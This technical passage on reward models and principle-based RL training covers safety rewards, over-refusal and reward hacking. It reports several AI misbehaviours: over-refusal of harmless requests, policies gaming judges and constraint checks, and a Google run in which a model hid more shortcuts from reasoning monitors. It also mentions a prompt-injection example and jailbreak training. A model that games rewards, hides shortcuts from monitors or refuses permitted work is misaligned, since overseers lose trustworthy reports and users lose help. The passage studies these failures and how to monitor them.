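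| "I've been thinking about hurting myself." | "I can't discuss this topic." | The response acknowledges the user's distress, gives no information about methods, encourages contact with someone the user trusts and gives details of a crisis line. |

A flat refusal contains nothing dangerous, so it satisfies "be safe" for all three requests. Correct instructions for stopping the Python process also satisfy it, so a GenRM might give both responses a 5. The length adjustment that NVIDIA used for Nemotron 3 Nano would then favour the refusal because it is shorter. The policy would learn to refuse a harmless question even though the GenRM had applied the principle correctly.

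The principle "Be safe and helpful" names both goals but doesn't rank them for cases where they conflict. Yu and colleagues tested how a similar omission affected RewardAnything, using pairs of answers in which the wrong one was longer and better formatted. The model chose correctly 75.0% of the time with the vague principle "Good responses are preferred", but only 65.8% of the time with a principle that included accuracy and detail without ranking them. It chose correctly 77.9% of the time when the principle put accuracy first and specified when detail should count.

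The specific principles in the table avoid the conflict only if the developer sorts the prompts correctly, because a prompt in the wrong group trains the wrong behaviour.

### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

OpenAI had used a method of this kind since the launch of GPT-4 and explained it in 2024 in *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*. The company found it inefficient to collect human feedback on routine refusals, and a change in its safety policy could make existing feedback outdated.

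The method starts from propositions, which are short true-or-false statements about a response. One is "Response is judgmental towards the user". Others are that the response contains a short apology and a statement of inability to comply, that it answers the request, and that it contains disallowed content. A fixed language model, the grader, scores each response on these propositions.

The desired propositions depend on which of three response types suits the request:

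- A hard refusal suits requests for criminal hate speech or help with violent crime. It has a brief apology and a statement that the model can't comply, without judging the user.
- A soft refusal suits requests about self-harm. It also declines, but the apology is more empathetic and acknowledges the user's emotional state.
- For harmless requests, the model should comply.

Rules then classify responses as ideal, less good or unacceptable, based on the combination of propositions that each response satisfies. For a hard refusal, a short apology without judgment is ideal, a judgmental refusal is less good, and an answer to the request is unacceptable. In a second set of rules, a fully helpful answer is ideal, a less helpful answer is less good, and a refusal is unacceptable. OpenAI's page labels this set "Soft refusals", but the rules only make sense for requests the model should answer.

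A linear model turns the grader's scores into a reward, which the training program adds to the score from a reward model that judges helpfulness alone:

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Here p₁ is the grader's score for the first proposition and w₁ is its weight. OpenAI fitted the weights on a small dataset of prompts with known response types, together with examples of good and bad responses. A small dataset is enough because there are only a few weights.

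The next table applies the formula to a request for hate speech. The numbers are made up for illustration. The weights are +1 for apologising and declining, −1 for judging the user and −4 for complying.

| Response | Helpfulness score | Added by the rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the hate speech | 3.0 | −4 | −1.0 |
| Apologises, declines and lectures the user | 0.8 | +1 − 1 = 0 | 0.8 |
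| "Sorry, I can't help with that." | 0.5 | +1 | 1.5 |

The helpfulness score alone would rank the hate speech first and the brief refusal last, but the rules reverse this order. Complying with a harmless request has to raise the reward instead of lowering it, so the program needs the response type before it can score anything. OpenAI also made the rules only as strong as necessary, so the helpfulness model could still influence qualities such as writing style.

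OpenAI compared the resulting models with two baselines. Models trained only for helpfulness were more useful but less safe, while models trained with human-annotated safety data were very safe but less useful because they refused more harmless requests. OpenAI reports that rule-based rewards matched the safety of human feedback with fewer wrong refusals and did not lower scores on common capability benchmarks.

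These propositions are effectively principles. The main difference between the methods is that OpenAI combined the verdicts with a fitted formula, while NVIDIA left the overall judgment to a GenRM. OpenAI acknowledges that rules are harder to apply to subjective tasks such as essay writing. It also warns that replacing human feedback with an AI grader reduces human oversight and can amplify the grader's biases.

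### Teaching the rules to the policy

With rule-based rewards, the grader reads the rules but the policy being trained does not. OpenAI changed this in December 2024 with deliberative alignment, a method for its reasoning models that teaches the policy the content of the safety rules. Other developers have since adopted it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes Reflection's version:

1. A model receives the written safety policy and a user's request, and produces several attempts, each with reasoning and an answer.
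2. A judge discards attempts that comply with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one.
3. A second model rewrites the remaining reasoning so that it weighs safety considerations in general terms instead of reciting the policy.
4. Reflection removes the safety policy from the prompt and fine-tunes the model on the requests, reasoning and answers.

The prompt omits the written rules at the last step, so the model has to learn to produce the relevant considerations itself. OpenAI's original method then adds reinforcement learning using a judge with access to the safety policy, so the two approaches are compatible.

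A policy trained only on a judge's scores gets much less information than one trained on reasoning examples. Suppose it refuses to explain how a pin-tumbler lock works and gets a score of 1. That score doesn't show whether the refusal was unnecessary or merely rude, and it takes many other scores to separate the two. A reasoning example can spell out that the mechanism is common knowledge and that nothing in the request suggests a burglary. Those considerations may then help the policy handle a question about alarm systems that never came up in training.

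Rules that the policy has learned are harder to change than rules kept with the judge, because changing them also requires new reasoning examples. Neither Reflection nor NVIDIA reports an experiment comparing the two approaches on the same model, so it is unclear how much teaching the policy the rules helps.

A model that reasons before answering can still over-refuse. It may notice an alarming word, decide that the request is dangerous and stop considering other interpretations. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) addresses this with two rewards for different parts of the same output. One encourages the model to explore a harmful line of reasoning when this is useful, and the other rewards a safe final answer. The trained model, SEAR-1.5B, learned to consider an unsafe response and then abandon it. It had the lowest over-refusal among a wide range of models, and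 the researchers report no loss of safety.

A drawback of the method is that it deliberately trains the model to produce harmful reasoning, so a developer who shows users the reasoning would need to filter it. The researchers also suggest that other kinds of exploration may work better than following the most harmful path.

OpenAI made a further change with GPT-5 in August 2025 by introducing training for "safe completions". This training focuses on whether the response is safe instead of whether the request should be refused. The model can therefore give a general answer to a chemistry question while leaving out dangerous details. This reduces the pressure to classify every request as one to answer or one to refuse, although someone still has to decide which details are dangerous.

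### NVIDIA's preference pairs and response modes

For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA taught its GenRM about safety through examples instead of principles. It added synthetic pairs to the human preference data, including some in which a safe response ranks above an unsafe one and others in which a safe, useful response ranks above a needless refusal. If the data had contained only the first kind of pair, refusals might have appeared only as the preferred response, and the GenRM could have learned to prefer them everywhere.

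NVIDIA also used prompt templates to produce suitable responses beyond plain refusal for Nano's fine-tuning data, such as encouraging a user at risk of self-harm to contact a helpline. It balanced the unsafe prompts with safe ones.

Nemotron 3 Super's fine-tuning made this choice of response explicit. According to *Nemotron 3 Super*, NVIDIA kept the earlier collections of unsafe prompts and added synthetic ones on over-refusal, demographic bias and the reproduction of copyrighted text. It then chose a response mode for each prompt, using:

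- information that came with the prompt, including its safety category;
- small classifiers that look for signs such as a risk of self-harm, the targeting of a demographic group or hidden hostile instructions.

The response mode determines whether the model should offer supportive resources, refuse with a brief explanation, or answer the harmless part of a request and ignore the rest. OpenAI's three types do not include this kind of partial answer. It is useful when a user asks for a summary of a web page that contains a hidden instruction to reveal private data. The model should summarise the page without obeying the instruction, since refusing would deny the user a summary because of what someone else wrote.

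As in deliberative alignment, NVIDIA next created a short piece of reasoning for each prompt about why the request might be unsafe and what constraints applied. The final response was based on this reasoning but referred to safety policies as little as possible. NVIDIA then removed responses that a content-moderation classifier flagged as unsafe.

The same sorting could supply principles for a GenRM. A prompt in the refusal group would get the first principle in the table of three requests, and a prompt in the supportive group would get the third. But when harmful prompts are rare, even an accurate classifier can fill much of the refusal group with harmless ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 prompts are harmful and the classifier is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It sends 95 harmful prompts and 45 harmless ones to the refusal group, so about a third of the prompts with a refusal principle should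 have been answered. Training on these would directly reward over-refusal. People should check the refusal group first, because it is small and a large share of its prompts are misclassified.

Super's main reinforcement learning stage also included two safety environments. One aimed to reduce over-refusal on safety-related prompts, and the other to improve resistance to jailbreaks. NVIDIA reports using the principle-following GenRM throughout this stage, but doesn't say whether it scored responses in these environments.

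| Part of Super's safety training | Role of the principle-following GenRM |
|---|---|
| Choice of response mode | None; NVIDIA used prompt information and small classifiers |
| Reasoning and responses for fine-tuning | None reported |
| Removal of unsafe examples | None; NVIDIA used a moderation classifier |
| Over-refusal and jailbreak environments | Not specified |
| Final RLHF stage | Main source of reward, with principles on safety topics |

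NVIDIA's statement that principles guide Super on safety is therefore hard to assess. Its description of the GenRM includes no safety principle, and the main results table in *Nemotron 3 Super* has no score for harmful compliance or over-refusal. As with identity, even a good score would not show how much the GenRM contributed, because fine-tuning and the safety environments also trained this behaviour.

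### Measuring both kinds of error

A useful safety test measures both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. A model that refuses everything would look ideal on the first measure alone, with 0% harmful compliance, but its over-refusal rate would be 100%.

Some studies of reward models still test only harmful requests in their main results. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained preference-only reward models on safety data with some labels deliberately flipped. Their method estimates how likely each label is to be wrong and corrects for it. When they used the reward models to train Qwen3-8B, the correction raised its safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 0.665 to 0.794. This is good evidence that label errors weaken safety training. But the main results include no matching test on harmless requests, so some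 of the gain could come from refusing more often.

XSTest is a common test of over-refusal, with 250 safe prompts, many of which sound dangerous, and 200 similar but unsafe prompts. A model that refuses whenever it sees the word "kill" will fail on a safe question about how to kill a Python process, and a model that answers everything will fail on the unsafe prompts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page, which covers results from 81 models, marks the test as saturated, so it no longer separates the best models well, and a high score doesn't show how a model handles harder cases.

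Smaller models still refuse many safe prompts. *STAR-S* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, wrongly refused 10.4% of safe prompts on XSTest and 15.3% on a similar test, OKTest. A fine-tuned baseline reduced the XSTest rate to 9.2%, while a prompting baseline raised it to 12.4%. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, so these changes are three fewer refusals and five more, which could easily be chance. Developers need a much larger test to detect improvements of one or two percentage points.

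### A policy trained on one safety principle

RewardAnything's case study is the most direct test of a written safety principle as a reward. Yu and colleagues wrote one principle that puts safety first but discourages "overly sensitive rejections" of safe or mildly borderline requests. Warmth, suitable humour and genuine helpfulness come second, with equal weight, and content and tone rank above presentation. The principle was not among the 200 they had written to train and test the reward model.

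The 2,000 training prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, without its preference labels. The researchers trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, each with a single source of reward, which was RewardAnything for one and a preference-only reward model from Skywork for the other. They chose the Skywork model for its strong RM-Bench safety score (96.0, against 90.2 for RewardAnything).

The principle-trained policy refused slightly fewer harmless requests and kept a high refusal rate on XSTest's unsafe prompts. GPT-4.1, as judge, preferred the policy's MT-Bench answers to those of the original model and the Skywork-trained one by a significant margin. The drop in over-refusal is the least certain of these results, because it may amount to only a few answers on XSTest.

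In one example, a user asks how to slash an ex-partner's tyres. The Skywork-trained model refuses and lists the legal consequences. The principle-trained model acknowledges that the user may be hurt or angry, explains how the act could harm other people and suggests professional support. The original Qwen3-8B also suggests talking to a friend or counsellor, so training mainly made the response warmer here.

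The reward model, RewardAnything, had other guidance on safety besides the principle. Its fixed judging instruction tells it not to endorse harmful content, and it was trained on verdicts from four language models that had their own safety training. The study therefore shows that a developer can adjust safety behaviour with one principle and no new preference labels, but not that the principle would be enough for a reward model without this other guidance.

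Another example from the same paper shows the risk of leaving safety out of a principle. A user asks for the perfect strategy for stealing a PlayStation, and the principle calls for gentle teasing. RewardAnything gave 1 out of 5 to a plain refusal with legal alternatives because it wasn't playful, and 2 to a response that began to list tools for the job. The reward model ranked the refusal higher, contradicting these scores, but training on the scores would have pushed the policy away from refusing. A developer can avoid this by applying principles about tone only to harmless prompts, or by adding a safety principle that takes priority.

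### Beam's safety training

Reflection trained a single specialist alignment teacher on both Beam's identity and its safety behaviour. Safety examples made up 1.6% of the teacher's fine-tuning data and included harmful requests, jailbreak attempts and harmless requests that looked harmful. The company built the safety dataset in rounds. After training a model, it searched for prompts that led to harmful answers or needless refusals and added them to the data for the next round.

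Reinforcement learning came next, with safety tasks making up a fixed 5% of the mix. A judge model labelled each response as an answer, a refusal or a pivot, in which the model redirects the conversation instead of answering. The reward then followed a simple rule:

| Request | Answered | Refused | Pivoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Harmful | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Reflection has already classified each request as harmful or not, so this judge doesn't have to weigh safety against helpfulness. That makes the rule hard to misinterpret, but it doesn't measure the quality of the response. A cold refusal and a supportive message to someone at risk get the same reward, so other training has to teach the difference. A principle-following GenRM could provide that training by comparing the responses that pass.

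Reflection used five harmful tasks for every harmless one, so a policy that refused everything would pass 83% of the tasks. GRPO reduces this problem because it compares responses to the same prompt, so it still rewards answering harmless requests. But the policy gets far more training in refusing than in answering, which may make it too cautious on unfamiliar requests.

The results fit this explanation, though Reflection didn't test other ratios. During reinforcement learning, the teacher's refusal rate on harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, while its compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. When the final model learned from its teachers, refusals of harmful requests fell by 4.4% and compliance with harmless ones rose by 9.9%. If each change is relative to the stage before, the final model refuses harmful requests about 3.5% more often than the fine-tuned model and answers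 harmless ones about 1.6% less often. A developer who measured only the teacher would overestimate both changes in the released model.

In early experiments with the same data and method, increasing the teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters also reduced over-refusal, by 48.7% in relative terms. The larger model was probably better at telling dangerous requests from those that only sound dangerous. However, it was slightly less safe, as its pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%.

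In Reflection's own conversational test, the released Beam refused or pivoted on 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones, averaged over harm categories and conversation turns. The two rates together are much more informative than a refusal rate alone, but the test uses nearly the same pass rule as the training reward, so it favours a model trained on that rule.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* places Beam on the Pareto frontier, meaning no model in the comparison did better on one measure without doing worse on the other. A model that refused every request would also be on the frontier, because no other model could refuse more often. Being on the frontier therefore doesn't show whether a model's balance is right for a particular use. A school, for example, might accept more needless refusals than a hospital laboratory would.

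Beam's biology results give an idea of how refusals affect experts. On 96 advanced research questions, each asked three times, Beam refused 4.9% of the time, the second-highest rate among 13 models. Its accuracy was 37.9% counting refusals as wrong and 39.8% excluding them. Reflection may have intended some of these refusals, since advanced biology can be dangerous, but a researcher with a legitimate question would still not get an answer.

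### Adversarial prompts

Users who want harmful help may disguise a request, spread it over several messages or place it beside a harmless question. Training only on plain requests doesn't prepare a policy for these attempts, so developers include them in the training data.

For Super, NVIDIA used an automated process that repeatedly modified harmful prompts to get past an early version of the model, then trained on the prompts that succeeded most often. This targets real weaknesses in that early version, but later training may remove some and create others. Reflection addresses this by running a new round of attacks on each new model. Reflection also trained Beam on conversations in which earlier replies were harmful but the final one was safe, so that the model learns to recover after a mistake.

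A disguised request can mislead the reward model as well as the policy. If a GenRM treats a harmful request as harmless, it may score a harmful answer highly for being helpful, and training will reinforce the behaviour it was meant to prevent. Reflection therefore gives its judge the original intent behind each jailbreak, and found that this made the judge more accurate. The judge also receives the earlier conversation when an attack unfolds over several messages, and for tool-use tasks it receives a description of the unsafe action.

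A developer can give a principle-following GenRM the same help by writing the hidden intent into the principle, for example: "This request seeks help with a burglary. The response must not provide it." The policy doesn't receive the principle, so it has to learn to recognise the intent from the request. The principle should describe what the response must leave out. If it only demands a refusal, the policy may learn to refuse every question about locks.

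Even extensive training of this kind covers only the attacks that developers and their tools can find. Super and Beam also have public weights, so anyone with enough computing power can train them further and weaken their refusals. Developers who deploy either model for sensitive uses therefore need safeguards outside the model, such as filters on requests and responses, and should also test these for needless blocking.

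## How optimising against written principles goes wrong

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, even when the high score is a mistake. If one response in a group of 16 exploits a gap in a principle, GRPO makes responses like it more common in later groups. This raises the training reward, the most visible number in the logs, so the model appears to be improving. Written principles remove some opportunities for this kind of reward hacking and create others.

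### Meeting the wording but missing the purpose

A principle usually describes something that a good response contains, and a policy can learn to provide that and little else. Under NVIDIA's identity principle, for example, a policy could state its name and maker in every response without answering the question.

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem using prompts that combine a request with a constraint on the output that a program can check. Given one request without a constraint, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a substantive explanation, which three judge models rated 9.33 out of 10 on average. When the answer had to contain exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4". This passed the check, but the judges rated it 2.00.

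The researchers then trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO, using the share of constraints met as the only reward. They also tested a remedy called CALIF. The table gives averages over five model configurations.

| | Constraints met (0 to 100) | Answer quality (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Reward for constraints only | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

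With the constraint-only reward, quality fell in all five configurations. This is close to a worst case, because the program that checks the constraints can't take their purpose into account. A GenRM could detect that a string of numbers doesn't answer the question, but NVIDIA's instruction to judge by "ONLY these criteria" makes it work more like such a program.

Yoon and colleagues explain the problem with Bayes' rule:

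P(response | request, constraint) ∝ P(constraint met | response, request) × P(response | request)

The reward covers only the first factor. The second is how natural the response is as an answer to the request, which the researchers estimate with the starting model's average log-probability per token. This value fell during constraint-only training, so it is useful to log as a warning sign. A fall is a reason for the developer to read the responses, but it doesn't prove that anything is wrong, because a policy that learns its correct name also moves away from what the starting model would have written.

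Rewarding this log-probability directly led policies to repeat predictable phrases, so CALIF rewards a range instead. The starting model answers each prompt once with the constraint and once without it. The log-probabilities of these two answers, both calculated from the request alone, become the lower and upper limits. Suppose they are −1.4 and −0.9, and a response meets every constraint:

- below −1.4, it earns the normal reward of 1;
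- between the limits, it earns 1.1;
- above −0.9, it earns 0.

Among responses that meet the constraints, GRPO then favours those that also read like answers. CALIF kept quality at its starting level, but its gain in constraints met was less than half as large.

A developer could adapt the method to principles by generating one reference answer with the principle in the prompt and one without it, but Yoon and colleagues tested it only on constraints that a program can check. A simpler remedy is to add a second principle that requires the response to answer the user's question, as in the cover letter example.

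### A policy that outgrows its judge

A GenRM can misapply even a well-worded principle. If it overrates one bad response in 50, it has a 28% chance of overrating at least one in a group of 16 bad responses. The effects of random errors largely cancel over many groups, but if a recognisable feature causes the errors, such as a confident reference to a source that doesn't exist, the policy can learn to produce that feature. A more capable policy can produce more convincing versions of it, which a weaker judge is less able to check.

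This problem led NVIDIA to build a larger GenRM for Ultra and train it on more data. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, GenRMs that reason before judging had reduced the problem, but "substantial failure cases still remain". NVIDIA doesn't report how often policies exploited the old GenRM or the new one, so it is unclear how much the new one helped.

The new GenRM started from a version of Ultra, so it was about as capable as the policy at first, but the policy then kept learning while the GenRM stayed the same. Because the two models have the same origin, they are also likely to get some of the same facts wrong, and the GenRM would accept those errors.

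A developer can create a much larger gap by accident. NVIDIA's general RLHF recipe uses Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters, as its judge unless the developer names another. This default is presumably a placeholder, but it would be a poor judge of a large policy.

When a judge can no longer score the policy's responses reliably, the training reward typically keeps rising while an independent measure of quality stalls or falls. The scores may also saturate, with nearly every response close to the maximum. NVIDIA recommends changes to training settings, such as a higher KL penalty, that slow or limit the policy's exploitation of the judge's errors. A lasting fix requires a better judge, because these changes don't correct the judgments and the policy may still find the same exploit later.

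### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A larger judge, or one with a higher benchmark score, isn't always better. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same policy, Qwen3-8B, with two GenRMs, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. RRM-32B has more than twice as many parameters, but the two were about equally accurate on three benchmarks, and the training reward rose steadily with both. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

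The researchers attribute the difference to the judges' reasoning. In their example, a user says they froze during a presentation. One response is sympathetic, and the other lectures the user about the amygdala. The GenRM correctly prefers the sympathetic one, but only because that response has bullet points. A policy trained on many such verdicts may learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy.

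To measure this, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair of responses, using human comments where the dataset had them. A checking model identified the deciding factors and tested whether the GenRM's reasoning included them. On the HelpSteer3 data, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts failed this test, compared with 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's.

The quality of a trained policy correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with how often its judge reached the correct verdict for the right reason, but at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the judge's ordinary accuracy. The comparison covered only a handful of judges, so the one collapsed run may account for much of the difference.

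*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) compared judges' reasons with those of human annotators. Wang, Liu and colleagues used GPT-5 to split each annotator's comment into separate points, then had a language model match each point to at most one of the judge's reasons. Even the best judges' reasons covered only about 40% of the human points. In one example, the user wanted advertisements of up to 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the right response, but o3 checked the length and noticed a missing product name, while o3-mini praised emoji and clear labels.

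Both studies then trained judges to give better reasons. Lai and colleagues rewarded a judgment only if both the verdict and the reasoning were right. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* scores the judge's reasons, then reduces that score to 0 if the verdict is wrong. The score for the reasons is higher when those that match an annotator's come early in the judge's list. If the annotator made four points and the judge's first, second and fourth reasons match three of them, the score is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4)/4, or 0.69. If the third, fourth and fifth match instead, it is 0.36.

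The next table compares policies trained with these judges and policies trained with otherwise similar judges that had learned from verdicts alone.

| Test of the trained policy | Judge trained on verdicts | Judge trained on verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| *R-Align*, 8B judge, average of eight benchmarks | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| *R-Align*, 14B judge, average of eight benchmarks | 59.4 | 61.7 |
| *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Arena Hard v2 creative writing | 62.0 | 69.1 |
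| *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Arena Hard v2 hard prompts | 19.1 | 21.2 |

The 7-point gain in creative writing is well outside the margins of error, but the gain on hard prompts is not. Creative requests often contain requirements, such as a word limit, that a judge relying on general impressions can easily miss.

Training on verdicts alone can make a judge's reasoning worse. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Careful checking adds little reward when a simpler cue usually leads to the same verdict. In *R-Align*, the 8-billion-parameter judge trained this way produced a slightly worse policy than the same judge without any training (57.6 against 58.1). Rewarding only the reasons also failed, because the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

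Neither study used written principles, but the problem could also affect NVIDIA's GenRMs, because their training rewards accurate scores and rankings rather than sound reasoning. A principle makes the reasoning easier to check because it specifies what should decide the case. If the principle concerns the model's name but the GenRM chooses the true answer for its friendly tone, the judgment is correct only by luck. A developer should therefore read a sample of correct judgments as well as incorrect ones.

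Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) explains that written reasoning is not a complete record of what produced a verdict. A judge may learn to cite the principle while relying on tone. Comparing its verdicts on responses that differ only in the name is a stronger test, because it shows whether the name changes the verdict.

### Behaviour that changes only where the judge looks

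A reward can also change what a model reveals without improving what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

During the run, the model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61%. But features of its solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

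If the total number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, every 100 at the start, 11 of them silent, would become 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. A developer who watched only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while silent shortcuts quadrupled.

The run was small and not part of any production model, so the effect may differ in size elsewhere. But in a comparable run where the reward no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in mentions. Google gives the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

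A principle can have the same effect on a model's answers. Suppose the principle is "The response takes no shortcuts" and the GenRM can detect a shortcut only when the policy's response mentions it.

| What the policy does | What the GenRM can read | Likely score |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the task properly | A plausible solution | 5 |
| Takes a shortcut and admits it | A plausible solution and an admission | 1 |
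| Takes a shortcut and doesn't mention it | A plausible solution | 5 |

GRPO would make the admission less likely without making the silent shortcut less likely. Replacing the principle with "The response admits any shortcuts" doesn't solve the problem, because the GenRM still can't distinguish an honest solution from a silent shortcut. If it scores admissions higher, the policy may add a stock confession to every response. Disclosures can also serve purposes other than informing the user. *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* reports that a model sometimes added warnings or disclosures with its own training in mind.

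A principle about what a model says about itself works only if the GenRM can check the statement against other evidence. For a coding task, the developer could give the GenRM a log of the policy's actions and write "If the log shows that the policy changed the tests, the response must say so". A response that leaves out the change then fails, and one that reports a change that never happened gains nothing. The developer also needs to penalise changing the tests separately, based on the log, so that the policy doesn't lose any more reward by admitting it.

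Other methods make hidden shortcuts easier to detect. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained models, before reinforcement learning, to acknowledge when a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's supposed opinion, had influenced their answer. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking from a model's internal activity rather than from what it writes. Developers should probably use such probes only for monitoring, because if the probes' output became part of the reward, training could suppress the signal without stopping the behaviour.

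### Effects on prompts outside the principle's scope

The policy uses the same weights for every prompt and never receives the principle, so training on one topic can change its behaviour on others. For example, Tülu 3 sometimes named Ai2 as the maker of other developers' models.

Training can also do less obvious damage, making a model better at the constraints it was trained on but worse at following instructions in general. Yoon and colleagues tested their models on three further benchmarks, with requirements much broader than the training constraints. Models trained only to meet constraints beat their starting versions in just 14 of 45 comparisons, while those trained with CALIF did so in 40. With constraint-only training, Qwen3-1.7B's pass rate on one benchmark, AdvancedIF, fell from 18.1% to 12.4%.

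Lai and colleagues found a similar trade-off between chat and mathematics. The 8-billion-parameter judge trained only on verdicts raised the policy's score on WildBench from 72.8 to 84.3 but lowered its score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 67.6 to 58.3. The judge trained on reasons as well made better judgments, and with it the mathematics score fell only to 64.2.

Models that learn to exploit some checks can start exploiting others too. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers fine-tuned models on examples of some coding exploits and tested them on others. OpenAI's gpt-oss models became more likely to use the unfamiliar exploits, while Qwen models did so only when explicitly told to hack. A developer therefore can't assume that a result from one model family applies to another.

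Adding a condition to the principle, such as "if the user asks what the model is", prevents the GenRM from applying it to the wrong prompts. But if training includes no prompts outside that condition, the policy has no way to learn where the behaviour should stop. The remedy is to mix in such prompts and score them by their own standards. NVIDIA did something similar for the Ultra teacher that specialised in following instructions and factual accuracy, adding general RLHF data so that the teacher wouldn't overfit to its specialised tasks.

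When a habit spreads, the developer needs to know which part of the training caused it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. For a simple habit, a short second training run without the suspected prompts may be enough to find the cause.

### Do written principles reduce reward hacking or move it?

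Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA argue that written principles reduce reward hacking. They describe reward hacking as a problem of precision, where a reward model gives high scores for features that few people would accept as signs of quality, such as length or agreement with the user's beliefs. A principle that names one specific quality leaves less room for such features. Programs that check answers have the opposite problem and may reject a correct answer because it says "180 minutes" instead of "3 hours". A language model that judges by a principle can treat the two as the same answer.

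Benchmark evidence supports the part about style. On RM-Bench, the principle-following scalar model lost far less accuracy than the Bradley-Terry model when the wrong answer was longer or better formatted. But RM-Bench uses fixed responses, whereas reward hacking involves responses that a policy learns to produce. The RLBFF experiments show that policies improved on general benchmarks, but don't measure how often those policies exploited the reward model.

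The opposing argument is that a principle only replaces one problem with another. A narrow criterion doesn't reward length, but it also doesn't reward any other quality its author left out. Yoon and colleagues found that answers got worse even with an extremely precise reward, which shows how damaging this can be. If the developer adds a principle for each new exploit, as the SALMON team did, the policy may learn another that no principle covers. Adding principles also doesn't help with behaviour that the judge can't observe.

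Each argument is right about different exploits. Principles are effective against habits that a developer can already name, such as padding or flattery, but much less effective against omissions and errors of judgment. Even when a principle only replaces one exploit with another, its wording suggests which exploits to expect. This helps only if someone checks for them during training.

### A monitoring routine

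Because these failures can raise the training reward or leave it unchanged, monitoring has to rely on measurements that don't feed into it. Before the run, the developer sets aside the test prompts and records how the starting policy performs on them. The routine then has four parts:

1. As in the small test run for a draft principle, judges from other model families score the policy's responses every 20 training steps, here on about 400 prompts on the principle's topic. They grade overall quality as well as the principle, since a policy that recites its name could get full marks on the principle alone.
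2. At the same intervals, people read 60 random responses and those on which the judges disagree most. If a hack affects 5% of responses, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of containing at least one example. For a hack that affects 1%, the sample would need about 300. The readers also check whether the GenRM's reasoning in a few judgments relies on the principle.
3. The policy answers about 300 prompts outside the principle's scope, including mathematics, code and everyday questions. A program counts signs of spillover, such as mentions of NVIDIA or refusals, and scores the answers that it can check. If NVIDIA appears in none of the 300 unrelated answers, the true rate is probably below 1%.
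4. A stopping rule, written before the run, specifies which results end it.

The stopping rule has to allow for noise. If scores on a 5-point scale have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 400 has a standard error of 0.05, and the difference between two such averages has one of about 0.07. A reasonable rule is to stop when the held-out judges' score is more than 0.14 below its best value at two checks in a row. Here is an invented example:

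| Step | Training reward | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.60 | 3.75 |
| 40 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| 60 | 4.15 | 3.74 |
| 80 | 4.35 | 3.70 |

The training reward is still rising at step 80, but the held-out score has been at least 0.16 below its best at two checks. The developer stops the run and returns to the policy from step 40. The stopping rule should also end the run if people confirm a serious reward hack, or if results outside the principle's scope fall by more than a set amount.

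Before restarting, the developer reads the responses to find out whether the wording, the judge or the mix of prompts caused the problem. Restarting from step 40 is safer than continuing from step 80 with a corrected principle, because the step-80 policy would first have to unlearn the exploit.

If the developer uses the held-out judges to choose between checkpoints and wordings, it will gradually favour policies that those judges overrate. It should therefore keep one judge and one set of prompts unused until the end, and have people read a fresh sample of responses before releasing the model.
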